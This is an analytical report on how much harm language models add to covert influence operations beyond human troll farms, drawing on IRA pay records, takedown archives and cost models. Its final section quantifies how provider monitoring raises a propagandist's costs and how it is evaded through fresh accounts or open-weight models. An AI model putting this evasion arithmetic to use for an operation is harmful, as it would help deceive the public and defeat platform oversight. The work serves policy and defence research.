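# What machine-written persuasion adds to the harm already done by human content farms and trolls

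## What is being compared, and how to measure the difference

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change the opinions or behaviour of a target audience. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) report in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that Meta and Twitter had removed well over a hundred operations from dozens of countries since 2016. Some of these relied on troll farms, organisations that pay people to post under false identities. The best known, Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), had accounts posing as Black Americans and as conservative American activists. Content farms are businesses that mass-produce cheap articles to earn advertising money from clicks and searches. All of these existed before language models, which are AI systems that produce text in response to an instruction. A model can now do the writing, and the question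 is how much harm that adds to what people were already doing.

Goldstein and colleagues compare a troll's tweet with a model's. The troll's tweet was the most retweeted post in an IRA-backed Ghanaian campaign that Twitter made public in March 2020. It links to a video and says that US police repeatedly tased a Black man holding his baby in his own apartment in Phoenix, then adds that "we" are not safe in our own homes. The researchers showed a model a few example tweets and asked for a new one to go with the same link. The model's tweet compares the police to a pack of wolves trying to scare a man away and calls this unacceptable. It is vaguer, mentioning neither the city nor the baby, but it would pass for the post of an angry stranger, and the researchers conclude that models can already match the short texts of real operations. Only the troll's tweet has a record of retweets, so the comparison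 covers the writing and not the harm, which depends on what happens after someone posts a tweet.

### The human baseline

The harm done with language models should be compared with a human baseline, which is what the same actor could do with paid writers, copying and simple automation, without a language model. Marginal harm is the harm that occurs with language models minus the harm that would have occurred under this baseline. Suppose a troll farm replaces its writers with a model that produces the same number of posts, of the same quality, through the same accounts. The marginal harm is zero, at least until the farm spends the money it has saved. Comparing the farm with a world free of propaganda would instead attribute all of its harm to the model, even though the farm would go back to using human writers if the model were taken away.

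Because the comparison is with what the same actor could do without the model, the harm a model adds depends on who uses it, even if the posts are identical. A ministry with hundreds of writers on its payroll has a high baseline, so the model can add almost nothing. A lone activist who can write only a few posts in an evening has a very low baseline, and if a model lets this person produce as much as an office, nearly all the resulting harm is additional.

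Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, and misinformation is the same kind of content spread without that intent. An influence operation doesn't need either, since a true story posted under a false name still deceives readers about who is speaking.

Risk analysts in other fields work in the same order. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then adds the models' effect. One practical advantage is that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a review of AI companies' policies.

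The weak point is the choice of baseline. The same review lists several in use, including human performance on specific tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date and a company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts baselines by whether they already include modern AI, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which kind they mean. If each new model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, total risk can climb without anyone noticing, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls a "boiling frog" dynamic. The human baseline avoids this problem because it is pre-AI, but paid writers can use models too, and the more of them do, the more researchers have to reconstruct the all-human operation from older campaigns.

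Machine-written persuasion usually involves people too. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at Africa, points out that human operators can supply strategic judgement, local language, access to accounts and the credibility of an established identity. A realistic comparison is therefore often between a staff of writers and a team in which a model drafts and a person selects or edits. How well that team works depends partly on the usable rate, the share of the model's outputs that are good enough to post.

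### An accounting identity

A simple product helps to keep the parts of the question separate:

**harm = number of texts × readers per text × effect per reading × damage per changed belief or act**

The first two factors together give the total number of readings. A text's reach is the number of real people who see it, so automated accounts do not count. The effect per reading, which experimenters call the persuasive effect, is the change in agreement or behaviour that seeing a text causes. Experimenters usually measure it in percentage points against a control group that did not see the text. The last factor is the damage that results from each changed mind, and it varies enormously. A few dozen people on a street can matter more than thousands whose opinion of a politician shifts slightly. In 2016, for example, the IRA used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an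 Islamic centre in Houston.

In an example with invented figures, an operation's paid writers produce 10,000 posts, which get 1 million views. A model then lets the operation produce ten times as many posts. Views rise only to 1.1 million, because the audience that follows these accounts and topics is limited and the extra posts mostly compete with the old ones. The example counts each view as one reader and assumes that one reading in a thousand changes a belief or an act.

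| | Paid writers | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Readers per text | 100 | 11 | 0.11 |
| Total readings | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |
| Effect per reading | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 1 |
| Changed beliefs or acts | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 |

If the damage per change stays the same, harm rises by 10%. Someone who counted only posts would have reported a rise of 900%.

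Because the factors multiply, a small difference in a later factor can cancel a large difference in an early one. If the model's posts were a tenth less persuasive than the writers', the overall ratio would be 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and a tenfold increase in output would slightly reduce the total harm. If they were a fifth more persuasive, the ratio would be 1.32.

A percentage increase alone doesn't show how serious the added harm is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI worsens rather than creates, but measuring the increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In the example, the marginal harm is 100 changed beliefs or acts, and how much that matters depends on which beliefs or acts they are.

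The identity holds exactly only if each average carries the right weights. The effect per reading, for instance, has to be an average over readings and not over texts, because a few widely read posts may persuade very differently from the thousands that almost nobody opens. It also says nothing about how one factor moves another, and several such links probably matter:

- More texts can mean fewer readers for each, as in the example.
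- Varied wording can protect reach. Operations often give themselves away through copypasta, one message posted many times in identical or nearly identical words. A model can reword every copy, so more of them may survive on the platform.
- Money saved on writing can pay for accounts or advertising, which raises readers per text.
- A more persuasive text may get more shares, and so more readers.

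The product leaves out harms that don't depend on persuading readers, and Goldstein and colleagues discuss two of them. An operation can distract people by filling their feeds so that they never reach a story the propagandist wants to hide. It can also damage trust, and may do so even after it is exposed, because people who know that fakes are circulating start to doubt authentic sources.

Public consultations are another case. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on net neutrality in 2017, much of the response consisted of falsified and repeated comments. Two years later, a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to a consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. Such comments can stop a consultation from measuring public opinion even if officials don't believe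 them. But people flooded the 2017 consultation using nothing more sophisticated than duplication, so a language model adds only whatever further harm comes from fake comments being harder to detect.

### Six steps for finding the marginal risk

The most explicit procedure for this kind of comparison comes from the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. They then applied it to seven published studies of misuse, one for each type. For disinformation they chose a 2023 paper by Micah Musser of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which models the cost of writing propaganda with and without a language model. The six steps, with their verdicts on that paper,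 are these:

1. **Identify the threat.** Name the misuse, the people who would carry it out and their resources. Musser does this clearly: propagandists could create content cheaply for influence operations.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Describe how bad the problem is without open models. Musser gives examples from the Chinese government and Russian agencies, but goes no further than the number of posts. What the posts did to anyone remains open.
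3. **Establish the existing defences.** Musser refers to the efforts of social media companies and model developers without analysing how well they work.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** This means evidence of harm beyond what steps 2 and 3 already cover. Musser shows that writing gets cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues find nothing on the demand for such content, on its effect in the real world or on whether it gets past current defences, and they think the cost of distribution probably overshadows the cost of writing.
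5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** Musser works out what it costs a propagandist to avoid monitoring on a closed model. The paper does not consider what platforms could do, such as moderating accounts by their behaviour and their networks.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Musser does.

Six of the seven studies were incomplete by this standard. Kapoor and colleagues say these six are not enough on their own to show an increased risk to society, though that does not make them wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against existing tools.

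Kapoor and colleagues built the procedure to compare open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. Several steps change when the baseline is human labour. The existing risk depends partly on how many posts a staff of a given size can produce, in which languages, and at what cost. Some existing defences work only because trolls cut corners or write in a foreign language. Moderators have caught them through copied text, misused idioms and repeated grammatical errors, and a model may remove all of these clues at once. Evidence of marginal risk has to come from showing human and machine text to comparable readers, or from following an operation before and after it adopts a model. The difference between open and closed models becomes only one of access, because a propagandist who loses an account with one provider can download another model or go back to hiring people.

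Here too, the procedure does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot detect kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. The second limit is a problem for this comparison because paid writers are a natural baseline for jobs they already do. No staff could have held a separate conversation with every voter in a district, so the baseline for that tactic is close to zero, and the question becomes whether it works at all.

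### The dispute from 2019 to 2023

People were arguing about machine-written propaganda before there was any to examine. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it withheld the full model out of concern about malicious uses and released a much smaller version. It wrote that such technologies were reducing the cost of disinformation campaigns. It also reported that GPT-2 took a few tries to produce a good sample, and that about 50% of samples were usable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit. In May 2019 it adopted what it called staged release, publishing increasingly large versions over several months so that people had time to study each one.

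OpenAI published the full model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell survey, people had rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, giving the medium model 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Because this comparison uses a post-AI baseline, it shows that the largest model added little to the one before it, but not how either compared with a paid writer.

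The comparison with existing methods came up the next year in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. The researchers monitored forums where people discuss misinformation tactics and fraud. They found talk of misuse, which rose and fell with media coverage, but no successful deployments. Because well-resourced groups do not plan in public, the researchers also consulted professional threat analysts, who saw no discernible change in those groups' operations since GPT-2. The analysts judged that language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that they were much better than existing ways of generating text, and because methods for controlling their output were immature.

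On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that they disagreed about whether producing disinformation with human labour was more cost-effective than automating it, but agreed that someone should study the economics.

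The most thorough forecast of the period came out of another workshop, a meeting of 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy in October 2021. Goldstein and colleagues published the report in January 2023. They organised it using the disinformation researcher Camille François's scheme of actors (who runs a campaign), behaviour (the techniques they use) and content (what the messages say). The last column below relates their forecasts to the accounting identity.

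| | Forecast | Obstacle without a model | Factor that would rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | More and more varied groups run campaigns; firms for hire that automate writing gain an advantage | Cost keeps poorer groups out | Number of texts |
| Behaviour | Campaigns grow; testing messages across platforms gets cheaper; chatbots talk to targets one to one | A person has to write every version and every reply | Number of texts, effect per reading |
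| Content | Messages fit the audience's language and culture; varied wording makes campaigns harder to discover | Wrong slang and copypasta expose the operation | Effect per reading, readers per text |

The report calls its task inherently speculative, and most of these entries are claims about what models could make possible. Its firmest judgement is that language models will be useful for influence operations. But a model can be useful to a propagandist without adding to the harm done to the public, as when a troll farm uses it only to cut its payroll.

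The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the marginal risk framework a year later, published a sceptical reply with the Knight First Amendment Institute in March 2023. Days earlier, someone had leaked LLaMA, then the most capable language model available to the public. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that models only slightly weaker had been available for years, but they knew of no documented case of malicious use outside a research study. They thought hidden misuse was unlikely because other kinds had come to light readily, including students cheating, a science fiction magazine overrun with generated submissions, and error-filled financial advice on the news site CNET. They also agreed with the philosopher Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies does not limit influence operations. They allowed that they could be wrong, but said that people should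 rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use a few months after the leak.

The argument from silence was the weaker half of their case. A magazine notices when machine-written stories swamp its inbox, but propagandists work to stay hidden, and lists of removed operations include only the ones somebody caught. Documented cases did appear in the following years. The argument about cost has held up better because it does not depend on whether propagandists use models. It says that the first factor in the identity was never the scarce one, and even solid evidence that models write cheaply does not refute that. The sceptics and the forecasters were close on one point, since Narayanan and Kapoor thought that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models, ahead of cheaper messages.

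The forecast about actors has since become easier to assess. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) used small language models on ordinary hardware to write political messages in the voices of invented personas, and used software to evaluate them. The choice of persona explained the output better than the choice of model, and when the personas had to answer counter-arguments, they became more ideological and more extreme. Olejnik concludes that both small and large actors could fully automate production. That lowers the barrier for the lone activist with the very low baseline. But no human audience took part, so the experiment is evidence about who can produce the texts and doesn't measure how many people would read them or change their minds.

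## What paid human trolls already produce, and at what price

The best-documented example of paid human trolling is the Internet Research Agency (IRA) in St Petersburg, Russia. Former employees, hackers, undercover reporters and American prosecutors have described its operation, and together their accounts are detailed enough to estimate the cost of a post.

### Inside the troll factory

The blogger Marat Burkhard spent two months there and described the work in an interview with RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Applicants wrote sample texts, first on the pros and cons of vegetarianism and then on humanitarian convoys in Donetsk. Burkhard joined a department of 20 people who worked 12-hour shifts, two days on and two days off. Each had to write 135 comments of at least 200 characters per shift, and earned 45,000 rubles a month for meeting the quota. Arriving a minute late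 cost 500 rubles. Managers, who earned 70,000 to 80,000 rubles, checked the comments for ideological mistakes and reprimanded Burkhard for mocking the wrong Ukrainian president in a cartoon.

The department posted in teams of three on the forums of Russian municipal websites. One troll played the villain and criticised the authorities, another answered with a link, and the third answered with a picture. For one assignment, they had to post on 35 forums the claim that NATO troops were serving with Ukraine's army. They also had to include a list of search keywords without changing the word endings, which is awkward in Russian. Burkhard doubted that real people read any of the posts.

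The company also gave its bloggers written rules, which Global Voices (2015) published in translation. Every post needed the day's keywords in its headline and text, a picture or video, and at least 700 characters on the day shift or 1,000 at night. Posts that broke a rule did not count. One employee wrote as "Natalya Drozdova", an invented woman with a blog and accounts on four social networks, who posted mostly trivia such as parodies of *Fifty Shades of Grey*. After the murder of the opposition leader Boris Nemtsov in February 2015, staff received a brief describing it as a provocation meant to bring protesters onto the streets. The employee made the same argument on Natalya's blog that day.

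According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, a manager said in 2013 that the company hired people because platforms ban bots, even though software could have posted more for less money.

### What a post cost

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, collected published figures on pay and output from three reports and converted the pay into 2022 dollars. BuzzFeed News found Internet Research Agency (IRA) job adverts from 2014 and 2015, and an earlier BuzzFeed article drew on leaked company files. The third report is from Fontanka, a St Petersburg news outlet whose reporter took a job at Cyber Front Z. Cyber Front Z appeared in March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and seems to have links to the IRA.

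| | Pay per hour | Quota | Posts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRA job adverts, 2014–15 | $2.86–9.53 | not stated | |
| Leaked IRA files, 2014 | $3.62–5.44 | 50 tweets a day | 5–6.25 |
| Cyber Front Z, 2022 | $1.41–2.78 | 200 comments a shift | 20–25 |

The adverts in the first row all offered 40,000 rubles a month. The threefold range comes from the exchange rate, because the ruble lost much of its value in late 2014, and from the working hours, which Musser did not know and put at 160 to 240 a month. Burkhard's schedule comes to about 180 hours a month. At the exchange rate RFE/RL used, that is roughly $4.40 an hour for 11 comments an hour, and both figures are within Musser's ranges. The second row is less certain because it assumes that the company spent all the money it set aside for cash payments, half of its budget, on salaries for 600 people.

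The lowest output figure is probably too low. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* reports that the leaked instructions also required bloggers to comment on news articles 50 times a day and run six Facebook accounts with at least three posts each. If one person did all of this, they had to produce nearly 120 items a day, or about 12 to 15 an hour.

Dividing pay by output, Musser gets a cost of between 6 cents and $1.91 per post, averaging 44 cents. Burkhard's comments cost about 39 cents each. Comments at Cyber Front Z cost less. Klochkova (2022), the undercover Fontanka reporter, describes a day there in *Cybertroops for the domestic front*. The pay was 45,000 rubles a month, the same as Burkhard's seven years earlier, but the quota was 50% higher. Assuming 15 shifts a month, each comment cost 15 rubles, or between 11 and 15 cents using Musser's conversion.

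These were good wages locally. A former troll told RFE/RL that the job paid 40,000 rubles when most journalists earned 25,000 to 30,000. Wages were only part of the cost. In the leaked files, the April 2014 budget for the project aimed at American websites was over $75,000 for 25 employees and their expenses, or about $3,000 per employee. That is well above any wage reported for an ordinary troll.

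### Why the estimates disagree

Published figures for the IRA's staff range from about 50 people to about 800, and figures for its budget range from $1 million a year to $1 million a month. They differ mostly because the sources counted different things.

The Russian troll operation had a small department that wrote for Americans. The Moscow Times (2017), summarising an investigation by the Russian outlet RBC, put it at 80 to 90 people at its height in 2016 and about 50 a year later, with funding of 60 to 70 million rubles ($1 million) a year. The U.S. Department of Justice also counted more than 80 people on the American project in July 2016. Pay started at 60,000 rubles a month, so paying 50 people the lowest wage would take at least half of the department's budget.

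The large figures also include work outside the American department. Meduza (2018) put the whole Internet Research Agency (IRA) at about 500 employees and $1 million a month. *Criminal Complaint* (2018), by the FBI agent David Holt, used the chief accountant's records to total the spending of Project Lakhta, a wider programme that included the IRA and several other companies and targeted Russians, Ukrainians and Europeans as well as Americans. The project spent about $12 million in 2016 and slightly more in 2017, including rent, rubbish collection and advertising. The American department's share was under a tenth. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that, in the first accounts Twitter released, IRA trolls had posted far more in Russian than in English.

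Headcounts also depend on whether the source counted desks or employees. Burkhard estimated 40 rooms of about 20 people, more than the 600 staff in the leaked files. Lyudmila Savchuk, who worked at the IRA in early 2015, told DIIS, a Danish research institute, that a few hundred people were at work at any given time. With day and night shifts, and two days on and two off, four employees can share one desk.

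### Civil servants, publicists and unwitting helpers

China's government seems to get its fabricated domestic posts from its own agencies rather than from troll farms of this kind. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, examined two years of leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people. They extracted 43,757 fabricated posts, 99.3% of which came from more than 200 government agencies, from the tax bureau to the district court. The secret commenters are known as the "50 cent party" because of a rumour that the state pays them half a yuan per post, but the researchers found no sign that they were paid per post or received any extra pay. They also found strong evidence that people rather than bots had written each post.

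About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs, and almost none argued with anyone. The posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, for example, the district reported within hours that it had created hundreds of posts about subjects such as local economic development.

The researchers' estimate for the whole country is 448 million posts a year. The calculation runs as follows:

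1. The archive holds 30,215 posts from a single year.
2. Of 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that looked like dedicated propaganda accounts, only 202 appear in the archive. Scaling up by that ratio gives 154,216 posts for the district, or 0.531 per internet user.
3. Applying this rate to Jiangxi, the surrounding province, gives 10.65 million posts.
4. Applying Jiangxi's rate to China's 618 million internet users gives 448 million.

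The last two steps are inconsistent. The third implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, but the fourth divides by 14.68 million, which raises the rate from 0.531 to 0.7255. Keeping 0.531 throughout gives about 328 million. Both totals assume that one district is typical of China, so the estimate is best read as hundreds of millions. The finding about who writes the posts is more reliable. It also undermines Musser's comparison of an average cost of 44 US cents with the "50 cent" rate, because the rumour that posters were paid that rate was false. The amounts would not have matched anyway, since the nickname refers to 50 Chinese cents, worth about 8 US cents.

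In the Philippines the work is mostly commercial. For *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, Ong and Cabañes (2018) interviewed 20 people who did it. Strategists with day jobs in advertising and public relations design a campaign for a politician. They hire anonymous influencers, whose joke or inspirational pages have between 50,000 and 2 million followers, and pay more to those who get more likes and shares. At the bottom, operators of fake accounts post material that the strategists have written. Some of these operators are freelancers with a daily quota, and others are junior staff in a politician's office who get no extra pay for it. One influencer who managed others said that real fans of a candidate produced 30 to 50 posts a day and the rest about five.

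Rappler reported that influencers earned around 30,000 pesos a month, and more if their posts did well. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a woman who works from home as a paid troll, using a few SIM cards. She has to share material at least 150 times a day and doesn't know who employs her.

About 100 American activists took the IRA's money without suspecting that it came from Russians, according to Nextgov's *Russia's Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017). Posing as American sponsors, the trolls spent almost $80,000 over two years and staged about 40 rallies. That is around $2,000 a rally, the price of several thousand comments at Burkhard's rate. Neither comments nor a language model can do what these activists did in person.

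Russian officials still post on a very large scale. Global Voices' *'One crap-news per week'* (2025) describes the social media pages that Russian law requires public bodies to keep. A manager of the programme said in December 2024 that there were 175,000 such pages and that just over 70% posted at least three times a week, which comes to at least 367,000 posts a week. But these pages carry a state label, so they are not trolls, and the count does not show how many posts a model drafted. Covert farms publish no such figures. The inside accounts of Russian offices described here end in 2022, so they do not show whether troll farms still hired writers in 2025 and 2026.

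### How much the operations posted

Twitter's archive of removed accounts gives the best view of total output. By late 2021 it held more than 200 million tweets, in 37 datasets from 17 countries (Twitter, 2021). The figures below for Saudi Arabia and Iran come from ASPI, an Australian research institute. The rest come from the Los Angeles Times, *Fighting Like a Lion for Serbia*, and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Cuba, the Internet Research Agency* and *Analysis of February 2021 Twitter Takedowns* (2021).

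| Origin | Accounts | Tweets | Tweets per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 11,318 | nearly 69 million | 6,100 |
| Serbia | about 8,500 | over 43 million | 5,100 |
| Russia's IRA, with 770 Iranian accounts | 4,611 | 10 million | 2,200 |
| Cuba | 526 | 4.8 million | 9,100 |
| Iran | 8,211 | 2.7 million | 330 |
| Armenia | 35 | 73,000 | 2,100 |

The most famous troll farm is far from the largest producer in the archive. Saudi Arabia's accounts posted about a third of it, and Serbia's posted another fifth, mostly cheering for President Aleksandar Vučić and attacking his opponents.

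These counts include more than written propaganda. Marketing firms ran some of the Saudi accounts, and some of their posts were commercial. Some accounts had been active for nearly a decade. The counts also vary with the method. ASPI's page on Russia has only 754,367 tweets, far fewer than Twitter released, so ASPI probably filtered the data. The Iranian total may be low for the same reason. The archive includes only the operations that Twitter caught and chose to publish.

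### Text that nobody wrote afresh

Retweets made up 59% of the Iranian tweets and 52% of the Russian tweets in ASPI's data. Much of the rest was reworded or copied. Vitaly Bespalov got his job at the IRA in 2015 after answering an advert that Time described as having no requirements. Another former employee recalled getting an email each morning with links, topics and directions on how to comment. "You just had to play with the words," he told reporters in WTOP's *Tale of a Troll* (2018). At Cyber Front Z, Klochkova's supervisor sent the team a screenshot of a comment celebrating the annexation of Crimea and told them to write just like it.

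Some propaganda is copypasta, text that users repost without rewording it. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Smoke and mirrors* (2023) traced identical posts supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. Of the users who copied one, 83% did so more than once, and they averaged eight each. One municipal deputy in Volgograd published 9,574 pro-war posts in a year and a half, or about 17 a day. An expert at the Free Russia Foundation, which supports Russian civil society, thought that where no troll farm was involved, state employees acting on orders had most likely written the posts.

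Musser argues that the cost per post already accounts for copying, because bosses set quotas knowing that staff will copy. If so, 44 cents is the average cost across new comments, which take a few minutes to write, and pasted ones, which take seconds. A model that replaced only the pasted comments would save almost nothing.

The largest case of mass-produced text is the 2017 net neutrality consultation, in which the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments. According to the New York attorney general's findings, summarised in *DeepCheapFakes* (Loukides, 2021), large internet providers paid for a campaign that generated nearly 8.5 million fake comments, and a single 19-year-old generated another 7.7 million. Together, these fake comments made up almost three quarters of the total.

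The industry campaign cost $8.2 million, or about 96 cents per comment, more than twice the average price of a Russian troll's post. Loukides calculates that GPT-3 could have written 8.5 million short comments for $8,500 and calls this a bargain, but that figure covers only the text, while the $8.2 million covered the whole campaign. The providers paid marketing firms called lead generators, and many of the comments carried the names of real people who had not agreed to them. If a model wrote the text, somebody would still have to supply millions of names and submit the comments. The teenager produced nearly as many comments without such a budget, so the text itself cost almost nothing even before language models.

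### What was nearly free, and what stayed expensive

Anyone who needed slogans, praise, repetition or a flooded forum could already buy them for pennies, or get them for nothing if state employees did the posting. More of this material adds little that the same actor could not have bought before. Four other kinds of text were harder to get.

The IRA paid more for writing in foreign languages, but the results were often poor. Staff who knew foreign languages earned 65,000 rubles or more when Burkhard earned 45,000. They also had to hold the right opinions, and Burkhard lost a chance at the English department by claiming to be apolitical. Although the IRA had tried to hire English teachers, most of the comments that BuzzFeed saw in 2014 were in barely coherent English. The IRA's own analysts noticed that American readers took pro-Russian comments for the work of ideologues or paid writers.

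Long original articles have no published price, but the quotas allow a rough guess. A thousand words have about as many characters as 30 of Burkhard's shortest comments, which together cost around $12. That is a minimum, because it assumes the troll writes an article as fast as forum comments and does no research. The longest posts the IRA's rules required were only 1,000 characters, less than a page.

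A believable persona takes months of work, most of it not propaganda. The Natalya Drozdova persona needed parodies and a complaint about a shopping-mall janitor before its views on Nemtsov could pass as a real person's. The IRA's most successful Twitter account, @TEN_GOP, posed as Tennessee Republicans. According to BuzzFeed News' *New Data Reveals How Some Of Russia's Online Trolls Went Viral*, it ran from November 2015 to August 2017, posted more than 10,000 tweets and gained nearly 150,000 followers. That is about 16 tweets a day, well within one employee's quota. The effort was in staying in character for 21 months, and a ban could undo all that work overnight.

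Replying to individuals is expensive because somebody has to read what each person wrote and think of an answer. Burkhard's team avoided most of this work by arguing among themselves in public. Chinese officials hardly argued at all. King and colleagues think this was deliberate, and that the government prefers to change the subject because distraction ends an argument more effectively than rebuttal. If they are right, cheaper replies would give those officials little reason to start arguing.

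## When a machine is cheaper than a paid writer

A troll's post already costs only 44 cents on average. A language model can draft one for far less, but someone usually has to be paid to read the draft before it goes out. In 2023, Musser published a cost model for calculating when switching to a language model saves money on posts about the length of a tweet.

### The price of a post

An employee who earns w dollars an hour and writes L posts an hour costs w/L dollars per post. At $4 an hour and 10 posts an hour, both within the range of the Russian figures, each post costs 40 cents.

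In a human-machine team, the same employee prompts a language model, reads each draft, perhaps edits it lightly, and posts it or throws it away. Three more quantities then matter:

- **α** is how many times faster the employee can obtain and check a draft than write a post from scratch.
- **IC**, the inference cost, is the price of the computing for one draft.
- **p** is the usable rate, which includes drafts that need only a light edit.

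The employee gets through αL drafts an hour, so each draft costs w/(αL) in wages, plus IC. Only a share p of the drafts go out, so every post has to cover the cost of 1/p drafts:

**cost per post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p**

Suppose that α is 5, computing costs 1 cent per draft and 80% of drafts are usable. In an hour the employee checks 50 drafts, which costs $4 in wages and 50 cents in computing. Forty of the drafts are usable, so each post costs $4.50/40, or about 11 cents, which is 72% less than a post written by hand.

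The team is cheaper when its cost per post is below w/L. Computing costs little compared with wages, so leaving out IC gives a rough condition of **α > 1/p**, where 1/p is the number of drafts it takes to get a usable one. If one draft in four is usable, the team is cheaper when the employee can check more than four drafts in the time it takes to write one post. This rule doesn't depend on the hourly wage, so it is the same for a farm that pays $2 an hour and one that pays $20. With computing included, the example breaks even at p = 0.09/0.40 = 0.225, when 77.5% of the model's drafts are unusable.

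An employee who spends longer rewriting each draft makes more drafts usable, which raises p, but checks fewer in an hour, which lowers α.

Without the reviewer, the only cost is computing. In the example, that is 1 cent per post, a fortieth of the price of writing by hand. The actual price could be lower. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, cost 0.006 cents per token (often a word or part of one), so a post of 40 tokens cost about a quarter of a cent. Musser allowed for up to ten times that cost when propagandists run a model on their own machines.

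But without a reviewer, the unusable fifth of the output gets posted too. In April 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were posting ChatGPT's standard message declining a request, which any reviewer would have caught. Musser therefore thought most campaigns were unlikely to be fully automated, except those that aim only to distract, where the quality of a single post hardly matters.

### Ten thousand imaginary troll farms

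Nobody outside the farms knows the true values, so Musser drew them at random 10,000 times from plausible ranges. The ranges for wages and output came from the Russian reports. The range for α, 2 to 10, has the weakest support because it comes from data on programmers, and no comparable study had timed propagandists. In one study, programmers using an AI assistant accepted 25% of its suggestions and worked 6% more efficiently overall, which implies an α of about 4.3.

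On average, the team broke even when about 25% of outputs were usable, with 95% of the draws between 12% and 51%. This break-even point depends almost entirely on α. When 75% of outputs were usable, the team cut the cost of writing by more than two thirds, saving about $3 million over 10 million posts. The most reliable models saved up to about 70%. The dollar figure is very uncertain, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mostly because wages and output vary widely.

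Drawing α and L independently produces some implausible combinations. At 25 comments an hour, the fastest pace at Cyber Front Z, an α of 10 means handling 250 drafts an hour, or one every 14 seconds, including the time to prompt the model. At 5 posts an hour, the same α allows a more believable 72 seconds per draft. Checking a short draft probably takes about the same time everywhere, say 30 seconds. Then α is 24 for the slow writer and 4.8 for the fast one, so the saving is largest where human-written posts cost the most.

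The savings are clearest for long articles. By the rough estimate from Burkhard's pay, a thousand words cost at least $12 from a human troll. Someone on the same wage could read a machine-written draft in about five minutes, for 37 cents. Even if the farm discarded half the drafts and used one of the most expensive models of late 2026, each usable article would cost less than a dollar. The weak point of this estimate is the share of drafts that are usable, which Musser warns may be lower for long articles than for tweets.

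### What monitoring can cost a propagandist

A company that runs a closed model can watch what its customers ask for and shut down the accounts of propagandists. Musser adds this to the formula with two more symbols. The detection rate λ is the chance that any one draft gets the account closed, and the penalty P is what it costs to get going again, mostly the time to open a new account:

**cost per post = (w/(αL) + IC + λP) / p**

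Each discarded draft also gives the company another chance to detect the operation. Musser sets the penalty at between half an hour and two hours of an employee's wages, $6.84 on average, and acknowledges that this may overstate what the company can impose.

In the example, an hour and a quarter of lost work costs $5. A detection rate of 0.1% raises the price of a post only from 11.3 to 11.9 cents, and a rate of 1% raises it to 17.5 cents. At 4.6% the price reaches 40 cents, and the farm no longer saves money over writing by hand. At that rate, an account would last for only about 22 drafts, or less than half an hour of work. The simulation gives similar results. If the only alternative is human writers and 75% of drafts are usable, it takes a detection rate of about 4% on average to deter the propagandist. A rate of 10% removes the incentive in nearly every draw, but Musser's summary for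 CSET describes that level as extremely hard to achieve in practice.

Suppose a propagandist can instead download an open-weight model that has no monitoring and is 90% as reliable as the closed model, so that 72% of its drafts are usable. At 9 cents a draft, a usable post costs 0.09/0.72, or 12.5 cents, which is 1.25 cents more than with the unmonitored closed model. Once monitoring adds more than that to the cost of using the closed model, the propagandist switches to the open one. This happens at a detection rate of only 0.2%, and better monitoring adds no further cost. Monitoring can therefore add at most $125,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

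The general version of this ceiling, with p₁ for the closed model and p₂ for the open one, is:

**maximum cost of monitoring per post = (w/(αL) + IC) × (1/p₂ − 1/p₁)**

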